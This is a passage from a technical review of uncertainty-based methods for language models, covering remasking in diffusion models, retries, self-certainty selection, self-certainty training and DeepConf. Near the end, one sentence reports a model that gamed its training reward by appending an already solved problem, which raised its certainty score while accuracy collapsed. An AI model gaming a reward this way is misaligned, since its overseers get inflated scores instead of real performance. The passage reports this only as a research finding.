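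Berrayana and colleagues applied this check to 100 Sudoku puzzles solved by Dream-7B, which revealed the cells with the largest margins first. For 24% of the digits the model wrote, revealing one true digit elsewhere would have changed its choice. Only 7.5% of these unstable digits were correct. However, 63% of all digits met the condition, and 23% of those were wrong. The remaining 13% didn't meet it, but revealing any one true digit wouldn't have changed them either, and 43% of them were wrong. Nearly half of all errors were therefore in digits that revealing one true digit wouldn't have changed.

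The check also requires the correct answer. Berrayana and colleagues point out that using the model's own guesses instead could hide the problem, because a confident wrong guess at one position can reinforce a wrong prediction at another. LookUM has this weakness because it fills its trial positions with the model's own predictions.

The model's internal activations may be a better measure of its uncertainty than its output probabilities. The addition study trained a small classifier on these activations to recognize when the information needed for a carry is available nearby, and used its score to choose the next digit. On 180 additions with chains of 8, 20 or 28, correct answers rose from 141 to 180 for PUMA and from 165 to 179 for LLaDA, but fell from 175 to 167 for the model with ordinary training and from 74 to 43 for PAPL. The classifier also needs training examples that show when a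 carry can be determined. These are easy to produce for addition, but equivalent examples for most reasoning in words are not.

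## Rewriting the parts a model is unsure of

A program can also use uncertainty to repair a single text instead of choosing among several. It removes the tokens or answers that the model is least certain of and has the model generate them again. This helps only if the uncertain parts contain errors and the second attempt is better than the first.

Masked diffusion models suit this approach because they can replace one token and keep the text on both sides of it. An autoregressive model has to rewrite everything after the change, so methods for these models usually regenerate the whole answer.

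### Choosing which tokens to mask again

ReMDM, one of the baselines in the LookUM tests, originally re-masked revealed tokens at random so the model could predict them again with more context. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (Schiff, Belhasin and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that ReMDM's developers recommend for LLaDA, which writes its answers in blocks of 32 tokens. Once the sampler has revealed 28 tokens in a block, it runs 32 rounds. In each round, it masks the two tokens that had the lowest token confidence when it revealed them, then fills two blanks. After these rounds, it completes the block as usual.

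A confidence score recorded when a token is revealed can't reflect tokens that appear later. If "New" was a good guess at the time, it keeps its high score even after "Angeles" appears beside it. Recomputing the probability of "New" at that point may not expose the error, because LLaDA without extra training mostly repeats the tokens it can see, even wrong ones, as Yu and colleagues found.

A sampler gets an informative probability for a token only if it hides the token first, as in the leave-one-out correction of finished sums. If "Angeles" is hidden and "New" is visible, the model will probably predict "York" and give "Angeles" a low probability, which exposes the mismatch. However, hiding every token in turn is slow.

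WINO, the method in *Wide-In, Narrow-Out* (2025), does all these checks in the same run that predicts new tokens. It adds a "shadow block" to the text, with one extra mask for each position in the current block. Each extra mask has the same position number as the token it checks but can't read that token. *Roll Out and Roll Back* (2026) uses the same scheme and divides each step into two parts:

1. **Draft.** The sampler reveals every blank whose token confidence is above a loose threshold, such as 0.6.
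2. **Verify.** It looks up the probability of each revealed token at the matching shadow position and masks the token again if this is below a stricter threshold, such as 0.8.

The check isn't fully independent of the token being checked, because the shadow position attends to neighboring tokens, which can attend to that token and pass on some information about it.

Both words of "New Angeles" could fail the check, because each is unlikely given the other. Masking both would leave the model with the same two blanks to fill again. WINO therefore masks fewer tokens than it revealed in the previous step, starting with those that have the lowest shadow probabilities. In this case, it would mask one word and predict it again from the other.

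Saber masks the tokens whose confidence has dropped the most since the previous step. It measures this confidence at visible positions, where the model tends to repeat the token. COVER instead approximates the effect of hiding each token by changing some of the intermediate results that the model stores for reuse. It can then keep the token, mask it or replace it directly.

### Comparison with plain unmasking

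*Wide-In, Narrow-Out* reports that, in one comparison, WINO was 2.6 points more accurate than the baseline and needed about 42 steps instead of 256. But that baseline revealed a fixed number of tokens per step, and a sampler that reveals every token above a confidence threshold can also save many steps without masking anything again.

In *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Frković, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared WINO, Saber and COVER with this simpler sampler, called Fast-dLLM. They tested LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B on GSM8K, MATH-500, HumanEval and MBPP, with outputs of 256 tokens. They ran each method at several settings and compared the best accuracies.

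With blocks of 32 tokens, the usual length for LLaDA, WINO beat plain unmasking by about 0.4 points on LLaDA and 0.5 on Dream, averaged over the four benchmarks. These differences are small compared with the statistical error. COVER scored about 0.7 points below plain unmasking on LLaDA and 0.8 above it on Dream, and Saber had no consistent advantage either. At the same threshold, WINO took up to 1.3 times as long as plain unmasking, because the shadow block adds computation to each run.

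With blocks of 128 tokens, the main setting in the original WINO tests, WINO gained about 1.3 points on LLaDA and 1.5 on Dream. COVER gained 0.8 on LLaDA but lost 5.7 on Dream. WINO with blocks of 128 was still less accurate than plain unmasking with blocks of 32. Long blocks are known to make confidence-based samplers less accurate, partly because the probabilities of end-of-text markers become unreliable. WINO seems to recover some of the lost accuracy, but shorter blocks avoid the loss with less computation.

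### Why most tokens come back unchanged

On HumanEval, WINO's shadow probabilities led to the same accuracy as hiding each token in turn, which took about 14 times as many model runs, so the small gains don't come from a poor check. Using the probabilities at visible positions instead gave no gain over plain unmasking, which confirms that the sampler has to hide a token to check it.

The weak point is the second prediction, which usually repeats the first. About 75 to 90% of the tokens that WINO masked on LLaDA came back unchanged, as did about 80 to 95% on Dream. The threshold explains part of this. A token with a shadow probability of 0.7 fails a threshold of 0.8 even if it is still the model's top choice, so the sampler will restore it unless the context changes. But Frković and colleagues also tried masking only tokens that were no longer the top choice, and this didn't raise accuracy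 meaningfully either.

They tested two other explanations for why the model put the same token back after it was masked. One was that the surrounding tokens had been chosen to fit the doubtful token and so made it look right. But also masking its neighbors, or the tokens revealed around the same time, didn't lower the share of tokens that came back and often raised it. The other was that always taking the most likely token ruled out alternatives. Sampling the replacement instead lowered the share only slightly and didn't improve accuracy. The model's own prediction at that position favors the original token.

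When rewriting produces the same token again, that is little evidence that the answer is correct, although the token itself may have been right. The share of tokens that came back was almost the same in correct and incorrect answers, at 74.6% and 77.9% respectively on GSM8K and 81.9% for both on MBPP.

### Errors that come from sampling

Masking tokens again helps more when the sampling method introduces additional errors. Frković and colleagues tested this by drawing LLaDA's tokens at random, which sometimes produces tokens to which the model assigns a low probability. At a temperature of 0.8, a setting that controls how random the draws are, WINO raised the accuracy of a single answer by about 2.6 points on average.

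WINO's advantage shrank to about 0.7 points when the model had 64 attempts at each problem and needed only one correct answer. At a temperature of 1.5, the gains were 1.6 points for one attempt and 0.3 points for 64. WINO makes the answers more alike because it masks the most uncertain tokens and then refills them with much less variety. On MATH-500, the average entropy at the positions it masked again fell from 1.15 when they were first revealed to 0.43 when they were finally revealed. This similarity between answers is a drawback for best-of-N, which depends on having different candidates.

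WINO also improved dUltra, a method in which a trained network gives each blank a probability of being revealed and the sampler uses those probabilities to choose at random which blanks to reveal. Adding WINO raised accuracy by about 3.2 points on average over the four benchmarks and took only about two more model runs per answer. dUltra reaches about 80% on GSM8K in 20 runs, while plain unmasking needs about 50, so dUltra probably reveals more tokens too early, and WINO can correct these.

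A result from Yu and colleagues fits this explanation. They tested Tolerator, which completes a draft and then refines it, on LLaDA-8B with 64 steps for 256 tokens. Revealing four tokens per step creates many mismatches, and Tolerator raised accuracy on GSM8K from 55.3% to 65.4% without training. ReMDM scored 54.8% in the same test, so even without training, the benefit depends on the method as well as on the number of errors.

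### Models trained to correct themselves

Token-to-Mask refinement, from *Remask, Don't Replace*, has a simpler rule than WINO. It masks a visible token again if the model currently gives it a probability below 0.7. It masks each position at most three times and at most half of the eligible tokens in one step.

The main tests used LLaDA2.1-mini, a 16-billion-parameter model that can already edit its own text. Its built-in editor overwrites a token only when the model gives a different one a high enough probability. In one example, a sentence about medicine, the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.41 and the better word "take" only 0.25. The editor left "eat" in place because it was still the top choice, whereas Token-to-Mask would mask the word so the model could predict it again using later context.

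With the same settings throughout, Token-to-Mask beat the built-in editor on 15 of 17 benchmarks. The average gain was about 0.9 points, and the largest was 3.7 points (six of 164 problems) on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. Token-to-Mask needed 2.0 to 3.1 times as many model runs. But giving the built-in editor more computation didn't close the gap on GSM8K, so extra computation doesn't fully explain the gain there.

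A comparison on GSM8K shows what the uncertainty signal contributes:

| Correction method | Accuracy (%) | Model runs per token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6 | 0.28 |
| Built-in editor | 89.5 | 0.26 |
| Random masking, up to 3 times per position | 89.8 | 1.35 |
| Random masking, up to 8 times per position | 91.3 | 2.88 |
| Token-to-Mask | 91.1 | 0.58 |

Random masking matches Token-to-Mask when given about five times as many runs. Much of the benefit therefore comes from predicting tokens again with more context. Using the uncertainty signal to choose which tokens to predict again mainly saves computation.

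These results are consistent with the re-evaluation of WINO. Token-to-Mask uses the model's probabilities at visible positions. That approach failed with ordinary LLaDA, but LLaDA2.1 was also trained to correct wrong visible tokens. On two models without such training, Token-to-Mask barely changed GSM8K accuracy, which went from 79.5% to 79.2% for Dream-7B and from 73.3% to 73.4% for LLaDA-8B-Base.

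Schiff and colleagues trained a model specifically for this task. Their method, ProSeCo, masks part of a correct text, has the model fill it in, and then trains the model to recover the original from the filled-in version. During generation, the model alternates between revealing tokens and correcting the text so far. They fine-tuned LLaDA-8B-Base with this method on about 400 billion tokens and compared it with a model fine-tuned the same way but without the correction task.

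| Training | Correction during generation | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 58.5 | 56.9 | 88.9 | 46.6 |
| Ordinary | ReMDM, recommended version | 56.1 | 50.0 | 88.5 | 46.2 |
| Ordinary | ProSeCo | 1.8 | 1.9 | 60.4 | 27.1 |
| Ordinary, twice as long | None | 62.8 | 56.4 | 89.6 | 48.1 |
| ProSeCo | None | 69.5 | 57.4 | 91.4 | 52.0 |
| ProSeCo | ProSeCo, most accurate setting | 72.6 | 69.3 | 92.2 | 55.1 |

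The correction procedure helps the trained model but severely harms the ordinary one, which solves fewer than 2% of the HumanEval problems when it uses the procedure. Training the model on its own errors also improves it when it makes no corrections, and this improvement accounts for more than half of the total gain on every benchmark except MBPP. The most accurate setting uses 1.6 to 2.9 times as many model runs as ordinary generation, but another setting reaches 70.1% on HumanEval with fewer runs than the ordinary model.

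ProSeCo's correction step in these tests revises every visible token, not just the uncertain ones, so its success provides little evidence about whether uncertainty is a useful signal. It does show that training can greatly improve the second prediction. Yu and colleagues' method needed only about 20 minutes of training on one chip, but the benefit was specific to their sampler. With ReMDM, their trained model did slightly worse on GSM8K than the original.

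### Rewriting uncertain code

An autoregressive model can abandon a weak answer partway through, or finish it and try again if the uncertainty is too high. Suppose the program makes a second attempt for a share f of the answers. If the first attempts on those questions have accuracy a₁ and the second attempts a₂, overall accuracy changes by

f · (a₂ − a₁)

A good uncertainty signal keeps a₁ low by selecting mostly wrong answers. It does nothing to ensure that a₂ is higher.

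In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of correction on three small models writing Python programs. A classifier used the model's internal activations near the end of each program to estimate how much the behavior of different attempts would vary. If the estimate was above a threshold, the model wrote a new program with random sampling. It stopped when the estimate fell below the threshold or after five attempts. If no attempt fell below the threshold, the researchers kept the least uncertain program.

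For comparison, the researchers had the models retry until a program passed all the tests, with the same limit of five attempts. A third method read the activations before the model began writing the program. If these indicated uncertainty, the model switched to a slower, entropy-based way of choosing tokens for the whole program.

The table gives the accuracy of the ordinary first attempt in percent and the change in points for each method.

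| Benchmark and model | First attempt | Retry if uncertain | Signal before writing | Retry until tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Llama-3.2-3B | 39 | −9.7 | +3.2 | +6.5 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 81 | −3.2 | −3.2 | +6.5 |
| HumanEval, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 61 | −3.2 | −6.5 | +25.8 |
| BigCodeBench, Llama-3.2-3B | 27 | −3.2 | −2.6 | +9.7 |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 30 | −3.9 | −4.5 | +7.7 |
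| BigCodeBench, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 18 | +5.8 | +0.6 | +20.0 |

The HumanEval results are weak evidence on their own because they come from only 31 problems. A change of 3.2 points is one problem, and the largest loss is three problems. But two of the three models had similar losses on 155 tasks from BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark whose tasks use real software libraries. The exception was DeepSeek-Coder, whose first attempts were so often wrong that replacing them could do little harm.

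Rakasi and colleagues suggest that the retries replaced correct programs with incorrect ones. The first attempt always used the most likely token, while later attempts sampled tokens, which is often less accurate for a small model. The classifier's uncertainty estimate correlated only weakly to moderately with correctness on HumanEval (between −0.20 and −0.48), so many uncertain programs were correct, and a₁ could easily be higher than a₂.

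The comparison with running code favors the tests because they also determine which programs count as correct in the study. Stopping at the first program that passes can therefore never lower accuracy. A programmer with only a few example tests would gain less. Still, the models often wrote a correct program within five attempts. DeepSeek-Coder did so on 87% of HumanEval problems, while choosing by uncertainty got only 58% right. On HumanEval, running the tests was also faster than relying on uncertainty, because generation could stop at the first correct program.

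Measuring uncertainty before the model writes was meant to save time by avoiding complete rewrites, but the method took 2.8 to 10.1 times as long as ordinary generation on HumanEval because it uses a slower way of choosing tokens. Its accuracy fell in four of the six tests. Uncertainty measured this early can reflect how hard the problem is, but it contains no information about which mistakes the model will later make.

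### A second attempt at multiple-choice questions

*Reinforcement Inference* (Sun, 2026) reports a much better result with a single retry. The main test used DeepSeek-V3.2, which has about 685 billion parameters, on 12,032 difficult exam questions from MMLU-Pro, with ten options each. The method computes the entropy of the model's probabilities for the ten options. If the entropy is above 0.8 nats or the top option's probability is below 0.6, the model gets a second attempt. The new prompt includes the question and the previous answer, mentions the high entropy, and instructs the model to discard that answer and solve the problem again.

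Overall accuracy rose from 60.7% to 84.0%. The method re-prompted the model on 61% of the questions, and accuracy on those rose from 42.6% to 80.8%. This corrected 2,912 wrong answers and introduced errors in only 107 that had been right.

Asking every question again raised accuracy by 23.6 points to 84.4%, while asking again only on the 61% of questions with high uncertainty raised it by 23.3 points. The uncertainty signal therefore didn't make the final answers more accurate than asking everything again, but it was useful for selecting which questions to repeat. Asking again on a random 61% should gain only about 14 points on average.

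The gain depends heavily on a weak first attempt. DeepSeek-V3.2 initially got only 16.3% of the law questions and 14.4% of the history questions right, barely more than the 10% expected from guessing. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much smaller and older model, scored 39.9% and 56.9% on these subjects in results Sun cites. The first attempts may therefore have had a problem with the prompt or answer format that the second attempts fixed. Law and history make up 12% of the questions but account for 28% of the net gain.

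To test whether the wording of the second prompt could explain the improvement, Sun used similar instructions on the first attempt, and accuracy fell. But those instructions included the statement that the model's "last output had high entropy" when there was no earlier output, which may have confused the model. A fairer test would use instructions to reason carefully, with no mention of a previous answer.

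The gains were much smaller where the first attempt was already good. In reasoning mode, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 76.0% to 78.7%. Two Qwen3 models gained about one point each, although they answered more than half of the questions a second time. On the easier MMLU benchmark, accuracy went from 91.13% to 91.18%, a difference of seven questions out of 14,042.

### Why the two studies disagree

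The code study and Reinforcement Inference differ most in what happens after the uncertainty check. Rakasi and colleagues sampled another program from the same small model. Sun gave a very large model its previous answer and asked it to solve the problem again, so the second attempt had more context and different instructions. For DeepSeek-V3.2, a₂ was 38 points above a₁, but in most of the code tests it was apparently below a₁.

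Showing a model its earlier answer is somewhat risky, since Cheng and colleagues found that failed drafts in the context usually lower accuracy. But they used only failed drafts, while about 43% of the answers that Sun sent back to the model were correct. Large models may also be better at ignoring a bad draft, as GPT-5 was in Cheng's tests.

The stopping rules differ too. Reinforcement Inference always keeps the second answer, however uncertain it is. The code study's method retries until the uncertainty is low, which favors confident errors over correct programs that look uncertain. The tasks may add to the difference, because an exam question has ten possible answers with directly comparable probabilities, while a program has many tokens and one wrong token can break it.

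When DeepSeek-V3.2 answered every question twice in Sun's experiment, accuracy rose by almost 24 points, even though average entropy also rose slightly, from 1.13 to 1.17 nats. Lower uncertainty therefore doesn't explain the improvement, and a rule that accepted a second answer only if it was less uncertain might have rejected many of the corrections.

Neither retry rule repeats a question if the model gave a wrong answer confidently. In Sun's main test, 510 of the 4,726 wrong first answers had low enough uncertainty to pass the check. Repeating those questions might not have helped much. When Sun repeated every question, including the 4,685 with confident answers, the model got only about 39 more right in total than with the uncertainty check.

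## Choosing answers and reasoning steps by self-certainty

If a second attempt isn't reliably better than the first, a program can generate several attempts and choose among them. In *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) proposed a score for making this choice with autoregressive models. It takes almost no extra compute because it uses probabilities the model has already computed. Later work applied the score to individual reasoning steps and to training.

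### The formula

Self-certainty measures how far the model's predictions are from treating every token as equally likely. At one position, with a vocabulary of V tokens, it is

C = −(1/V) · Σ log(V · pⱼ), summed over all tokens j in the vocabulary

The self-certainty of an output is the average of C over its positions. C is zero for a uniform distribution and has no upper limit.

For the peaked distribution 0.98, 0.01, 0.01, multiplying each probability by V = 3 gives 2.94, 0.03 and 0.03. Their logarithms are 1.08, −3.51 and −3.51, which average −1.98, so C is 1.98. The same steps give a C of 0.01 for the nearly flat distribution 0.40, 0.30, 0.30.

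Entropy weights each token by its probability, so tokens the model would almost never write barely count. Self-certainty gives every token the same weight. A real vocabulary can have more than 100,000 tokens, nearly all of them implausible at any given position, so the score mostly reflects how firmly the model rules these out. This can reverse a comparison:

| Distribution | Entropy (nats) | Self-certainty |
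|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.98 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 1.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.50, 0.4999, 0.0001 | 0.69 | 2.43 |

In the third row, the model splits most of its probability between two tokens, yet its self-certainty is the highest of the three rows because it gives the last token almost no probability. High self-certainty therefore doesn't always mean that the model strongly favors one token.

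Sequence probability uses only the tokens the model wrote, and because it is a product of their probabilities, it shrinks with length. Averaging the log-probabilities removes this penalty, but Kang and colleagues found that the average tended to favor longer responses on LiveBench-Math, a set of recent mathematics problems. Entropy also tended to favor longer responses, while self-certainty was largely unrelated to length. Average log-probability also favored responses that never reached an answer, including some that repeated themselves.

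### Best-of-N against majority voting

Kang and colleagues sampled up to 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over five repetitions. "One answer" is the first response with a readable answer. In CRUXEval-O, the model predicts the output of short Python programs. The last column shows results for self-certainty combined with voting.

| Benchmark | Candidates | One answer | Majority voting | Self-certainty | Combined |
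|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 8 | 17.7 | 22.5 | 20.9 | 23.2 |
| | 32 | 17.7 | 26.3 | 22.0 | 26.7 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 82.1 | 89.4 | 87.3 | 89.5 |
| | 64 | 82.1 | 91.0 | 88.9 | 91.0 |
| MATH | 8 | 49.1 | 58.6 | 54.6 | 58.9 |
| | 64 | 49.1 | 63.4 | 56.7 | 64.1 |
| CRUXEval-O | 8 | 42.9 | 47.6 | 45.4 | 47.9 |
| | 64 | 42.9 | 50.4 | 45.8 | 50.9 |

Choosing answers by self-certainty clearly beats taking one answer, but it does worse than majority voting in every row. Adding candidates doesn't close the gap, which on MATH grows from 4.0 points with 8 candidates to 6.7 with 64. On LiveBench-Math, self-certainty is the only uncertainty measure that keeps improving up to 64 candidates, while the others level off or decline after 16.

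The paper describes this steady improvement as similar to that of reward models, but its experiments don't include one. Self-certainty alone doesn't beat majority voting, while well-trained reward models did in earlier work that Kang and colleagues cite. But in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), best-of-N with a standard reward model gained and then lost accuracy on GSM8K as the number of candidates grew.

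Self-certainty is most useful where voting is impossible, as in code generation, where two correct programs rarely have identical text. On LiveCodeBench, choosing by self-certainty beat greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token) with both the Llama model and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but it scored far below an oracle that picks a correct candidate whenever there is one.

### Combining the score with votes

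To combine the two signals, Kang and colleagues rank the N responses by self-certainty and give the response at rank r

(N − r + 1)^p votes

With p = 0, this is ordinary majority voting, and with a very large p, the top-ranked response always wins. Suppose that, of five responses, the two with the highest self-certainty give the right answer and the other three agree on a wrong one. Majority voting chooses the wrong answer by 3 to 2. With p = 1, the right answer gets 5 + 4 = 9 votes and the wrong one gets 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

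The combined column in the table uses p = 1.2. It beats majority voting by less than one point in every row. On MATH, the best p rose from 0.5 with 8 candidates to 1.2 with 64. Tuning p on the test questions makes such small gains look slightly larger than they would be on new questions. With 64 candidates for medium-difficulty MATH problems, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 88.1% with the combination, 87.6% with majority voting and 84.1% with self-certainty alone.

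Confident errors can mislead selection by self-certainty, as one failed variant shows. When the researchers averaged self-certainty over all responses with the same answer and chose the answer with the highest average, accuracy on MATH was 46.9% with 8 candidates and 32.9% with 64, compared with 49.1% for a single answer. An answer that appears only once can be chosen because of one unusually high score, and a larger sample contains more such answers. Voting protects against them because an isolated error gets no votes from other responses.

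### Does an early mistake lower the score?

Kang and colleagues argue that averaging self-certainty over the whole response can catch early mistakes because a mistake also lowers certainty in the steps after it. Their evidence is a comparison of two worked solutions to one quadratic equation. One solution has an error in its first step. Its later calculations contain no new errors, but they have lower self-certainty than the steps of the correct solution. Average log-probability doesn't show this difference.

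But the faulty solution factors the equation, while the correct one uses the quadratic formula, so the difference in method may account for some of the gap. In the paper's larger comparison, correct responses also score higher on average than incorrect ones, but it pools responses to many questions, so question difficulty could explain much of that difference, as in Zhou and colleagues' results.

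### Choosing one reasoning step at a time

Best-of-N has to finish a response before it can reject it. Legrand, Kardos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, apply self-certainty during generation instead:

1. The model writes k candidates for the next reasoning step. A step usually ends at a blank line and has between 5 and 300 tokens.
2. The program computes the average self-certainty of each candidate, keeps the highest and discards the rest.
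3. The model continues from the step that was kept, until it gives an answer or reaches 40 steps.

The tests used k = 2, 4 and 8 with five small instruction-tuned models, three from Qwen2.5 (0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters) and two from Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion). The questions were MATH500 and 100 problems from a GSM8K variant, in English and Danish.

The method beat greedy decoding, even with only two candidates per step. It matched or beat majority voting with the same number of samples in many comparisons, but not all. The paper plots these accuracies but doesn't list them. The largest gain it mentions is for Qwen2.5-1.5B in Danish, where accuracy rose as much as fourfold. A fourfold gain requires a baseline of 25% or less, so some of it may have come from getting the model to write a usable answer at all.

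Majority voting is a weak baseline with two samples. The two votes either agree or tie, so on average the result is no more accurate than a single sample. The comparisons with four and eight samples are therefore better tests.

Generating k candidates for every step takes about as much compute as generating k full solutions, if the steps are of similar length. For a ten-step solution, k = 8 means generating 80 steps, the same as majority voting over eight solutions. Generation also has to pause after every step until the slowest candidate is finished, while full solutions can run in parallel without waiting for each other.

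### Are early choices more important?

Legrand and colleagues then had Qwen2.5-3B generate 16 candidates per step on 100 MATH500 problems and varied the number of steps after which selection stopped. Accuracy was highest when selection covered only the first one to five steps, and lower when it covered every step, up to the limit of 40. So they tried 16 candidates for only the first three steps on all five models, which gave most of the gain. A ten-step solution then requires generating 3 × 16 + 7 = 55 steps, compared with 160 when every step has 16 candidates.

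This result is useful for saving computation, but it is weaker evidence that early choices matter more than late ones, because the experiment never selected at late steps only. Three rounds of selection may help wherever they occur, and 40 may be too many. With only 100 problems, a difference of several points can also easily be due to chance.

Two other observations fit the idea that early steps matter. Correct solutions had higher self-certainty from the first steps on, though this comparison again pools different questions. The gap in score between the chosen candidate and the alternatives also shrank as a solution progressed, especially in correct ones. The score therefore gives less basis for choosing among later candidates, but the smaller gap doesn't show whether those candidates differ in correctness.

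The success of early selection is somewhat surprising, because Zhou and colleagues found that certainty over the opening of a response barely separates right from wrong answers to the same question. Both results can be true, because small models may benefit from clear, conventional openings even if the score doesn't show which of two reasonable openings contains an error. Certainty is also higher for digits and mathematical symbols, so the rule may favor steps with calculations over steps explained in words.

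### Training a model to be more self-certain

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes Intuitor, a method that trains a model to increase its self-certainty. For each question, the model writes several answers, and training makes those with above-average self-certainty more likely. The training never uses the correct answers to the questions.

This works well at first. Ten training steps raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 67.3% to 81.1% on GSM8K and from 54.4% to 61.8% on MATH500. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen slightly, to 79.2% and 61.2%. Training with the correct answers reached 82.6% and 63.6%.

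The early gains don't always last. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor. Its accuracy on MATH fell from 73.4% at step 30 to 0% at step 80, while its average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5. In one example from the end of training, the model had to list the divisors of 284. It calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but left 142 off the list, then rechecked the list and gave a wrong answer. Its self-certainty was 101.6, compared with 93.7 for an earlier version that answered correctly.

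Lu and colleagues also tried rewarding the two most self-certain of eight answers equally. Accuracy rose to 75.9% and then fell to 6.1%, so the collapse doesn't depend on a few extreme scores. The ranking itself stops being useful for picking out correct answers, and best-of-N relies on the same kind of ranking.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall for every reward they tested that was derived from the model itself. They attribute it to sharpening, in which training strengthens the model's existing preferences. This helps when the model is initially more confident in correct answers and hurts when it isn't. *No Free Lunch* (2025) adds that such training does little for instruction-tuned models.

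### How accuracy can rise and then fall

A small example constructed by Lu and colleagues shows how this can happen. An answer has two tokens, and the first determines whether it is correct. There are three possible openings:

| Opening | Initial probability | Self-certainty relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Common wrong one | 0.80 | 0 |
| Right one | 0.19 | +1 |
| Rare wrong one | 0.01 | +2 |

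The scores differ because the model is more certain about the second token after some openings than after others. Training on self-certainty multiplies each opening's probability by e^(dθ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here d is the opening's score in the last column, and θ grows as training continues.

At first, probability moves mainly from the common wrong opening to the right one, and the chance of a correct answer rises from 19% to a peak of 51.5% at θ = 2.19. But the rare wrong opening gains probability relative to the right one at the same rate as the right one gains relative to the common wrong one. The chance of a correct answer then falls to 25% at θ = 4 and 4.5% at θ = 6, while average self-certainty keeps rising.

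The proof shows only that a collapse is possible. It assumes a single question and no penalty for moving away from the original model, and the rare wrong opening has the highest score by design.

### What carries over to selection

Best-of-N leaves the model's weights alone, but the same three openings cause trouble there too. As in the earlier LookUM example, success requires that no candidate has the rare wrong opening and at least one has the right opening, which has the probability

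0.99^N − 0.80^N

The figure is 19% for one candidate and 75% for eight, peaks at 82% for 15, then falls to 53% for 64 and 8% for 256. So the ordering is the part of the argument that carries over, and it also sets the limit in Iyengar's analysis of best-of-N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, quality under best-of-N can change direction at most once as N grows. It can rise and then fall, fall and then rise, rise throughout, or fall throughout.

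The peak is much higher for selection (82%) than for training (51.5%), so numbers from one don't apply to the other. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) explains that best-of-N selection approximates the kind of reweighting used in the training example only under some conditions.

Best-of-N selection also avoids the unlimited rise in self-certainty seen in training. Training can produce outputs that the original model would almost never write. In one of Zhao and colleagues' runs, scored by a fixed copy of the original model, the model learned to add an already solved problem to its answers, which raised its average certainty while accuracy collapsed. With fixed weights, best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely as before, so an error with a probability of 1% has at most an 8% chance of being chosen from eight candidates. The damage also ends as soon as the program uses fewer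 candidates.

In Kang and colleagues' results, the accuracy of choosing by self-certainty doesn't decline up to 64 candidates, so errors of this kind can't dominate on their benchmarks. Accuracy could still fall on some questions without lowering the average. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) proposes to stop sampling early, which improved accuracy on datasets where more candidates would have lowered it.

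Selecting at every step weakens the protection that fixed weights give, because the limit of N applies again at each step. If 1% of the candidates at any step contain an error that gets the highest score, a ten-step solution generated without selection includes such an error about 10% of the time. With 16 candidates at every step, this rises to about 80% (1 − 0.99^160). With 16 candidates at only the first three steps, it is about 42%. This could be why Legrand's method did worse when it selected at every step, although the experiment didn't check whether the additional failures were confident errors.

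## Stopping low-confidence reasoning early (DeepConf)

Choosing answers by self-certainty means waiting until each response is complete. On competition mathematics, a reasoning model may write 20,000 tokens per attempt, so finishing an attempt that has already gone wrong wastes a lot of computation. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed DeepConf, which computes a similar score while the model writes and stops an attempt when the score falls too low. DeepConf then chooses the answer by a vote among the finished attempts. The paper first appeared in August 2025, and a later version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

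### A score based on the 20 likeliest tokens

At each position, DeepConf takes the k most likely tokens and averages their negative log-probabilities:

C = −(1/k) · (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_k)

Fu and colleagues use k = 20. They call C "token confidence", but C isn't the probability of the top token, so the name *DeepConf confidence* is clearer.

A peaked distribution scores high because the score averages negative logarithms, which are large for unlikely tokens. With k = 3, the probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have negative logarithms of 0.02, 4.61 and 4.61, which average 3.08. The flatter distribution 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 gives 0.92, 1.20 and 1.20, which average 1.11.

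If k covered the whole vocabulary, DeepConf confidence would equal self-certainty plus a constant and produce the same rankings. With k = 20 the two measures differ, but DeepConf confidence, like self-certainty, can still be higher when two tokens are nearly tied than when one is the clear favorite.

### Windows and tails

An average over a whole trace can hide one bad stretch. Say a trace has 20,480 tokens with a DeepConf confidence of 17, except for 2,048 tokens in the middle where it drops to 12. The average over the trace is still 16.5. Fu and colleagues therefore average over a sliding window of the latest 2,048 tokens and derive several scores for the trace:

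- The *lowest-window score* is the lowest average of any window, which is 12 in the example.
- The *bottom-10% score* is the mean of the lowest tenth of the windows.
- The *tail score* is the average over the last 2,048 tokens.

Averaging over a window can also obscure a short mistake. If a faulty 100-token line scores 5 points lower than the rest of the window, the window's average falls by only 0.24.

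### Weighting votes and filtering traces

DeepConf combines the traces by *confidence-weighted voting*. It adds up the scores of the traces that reached each answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

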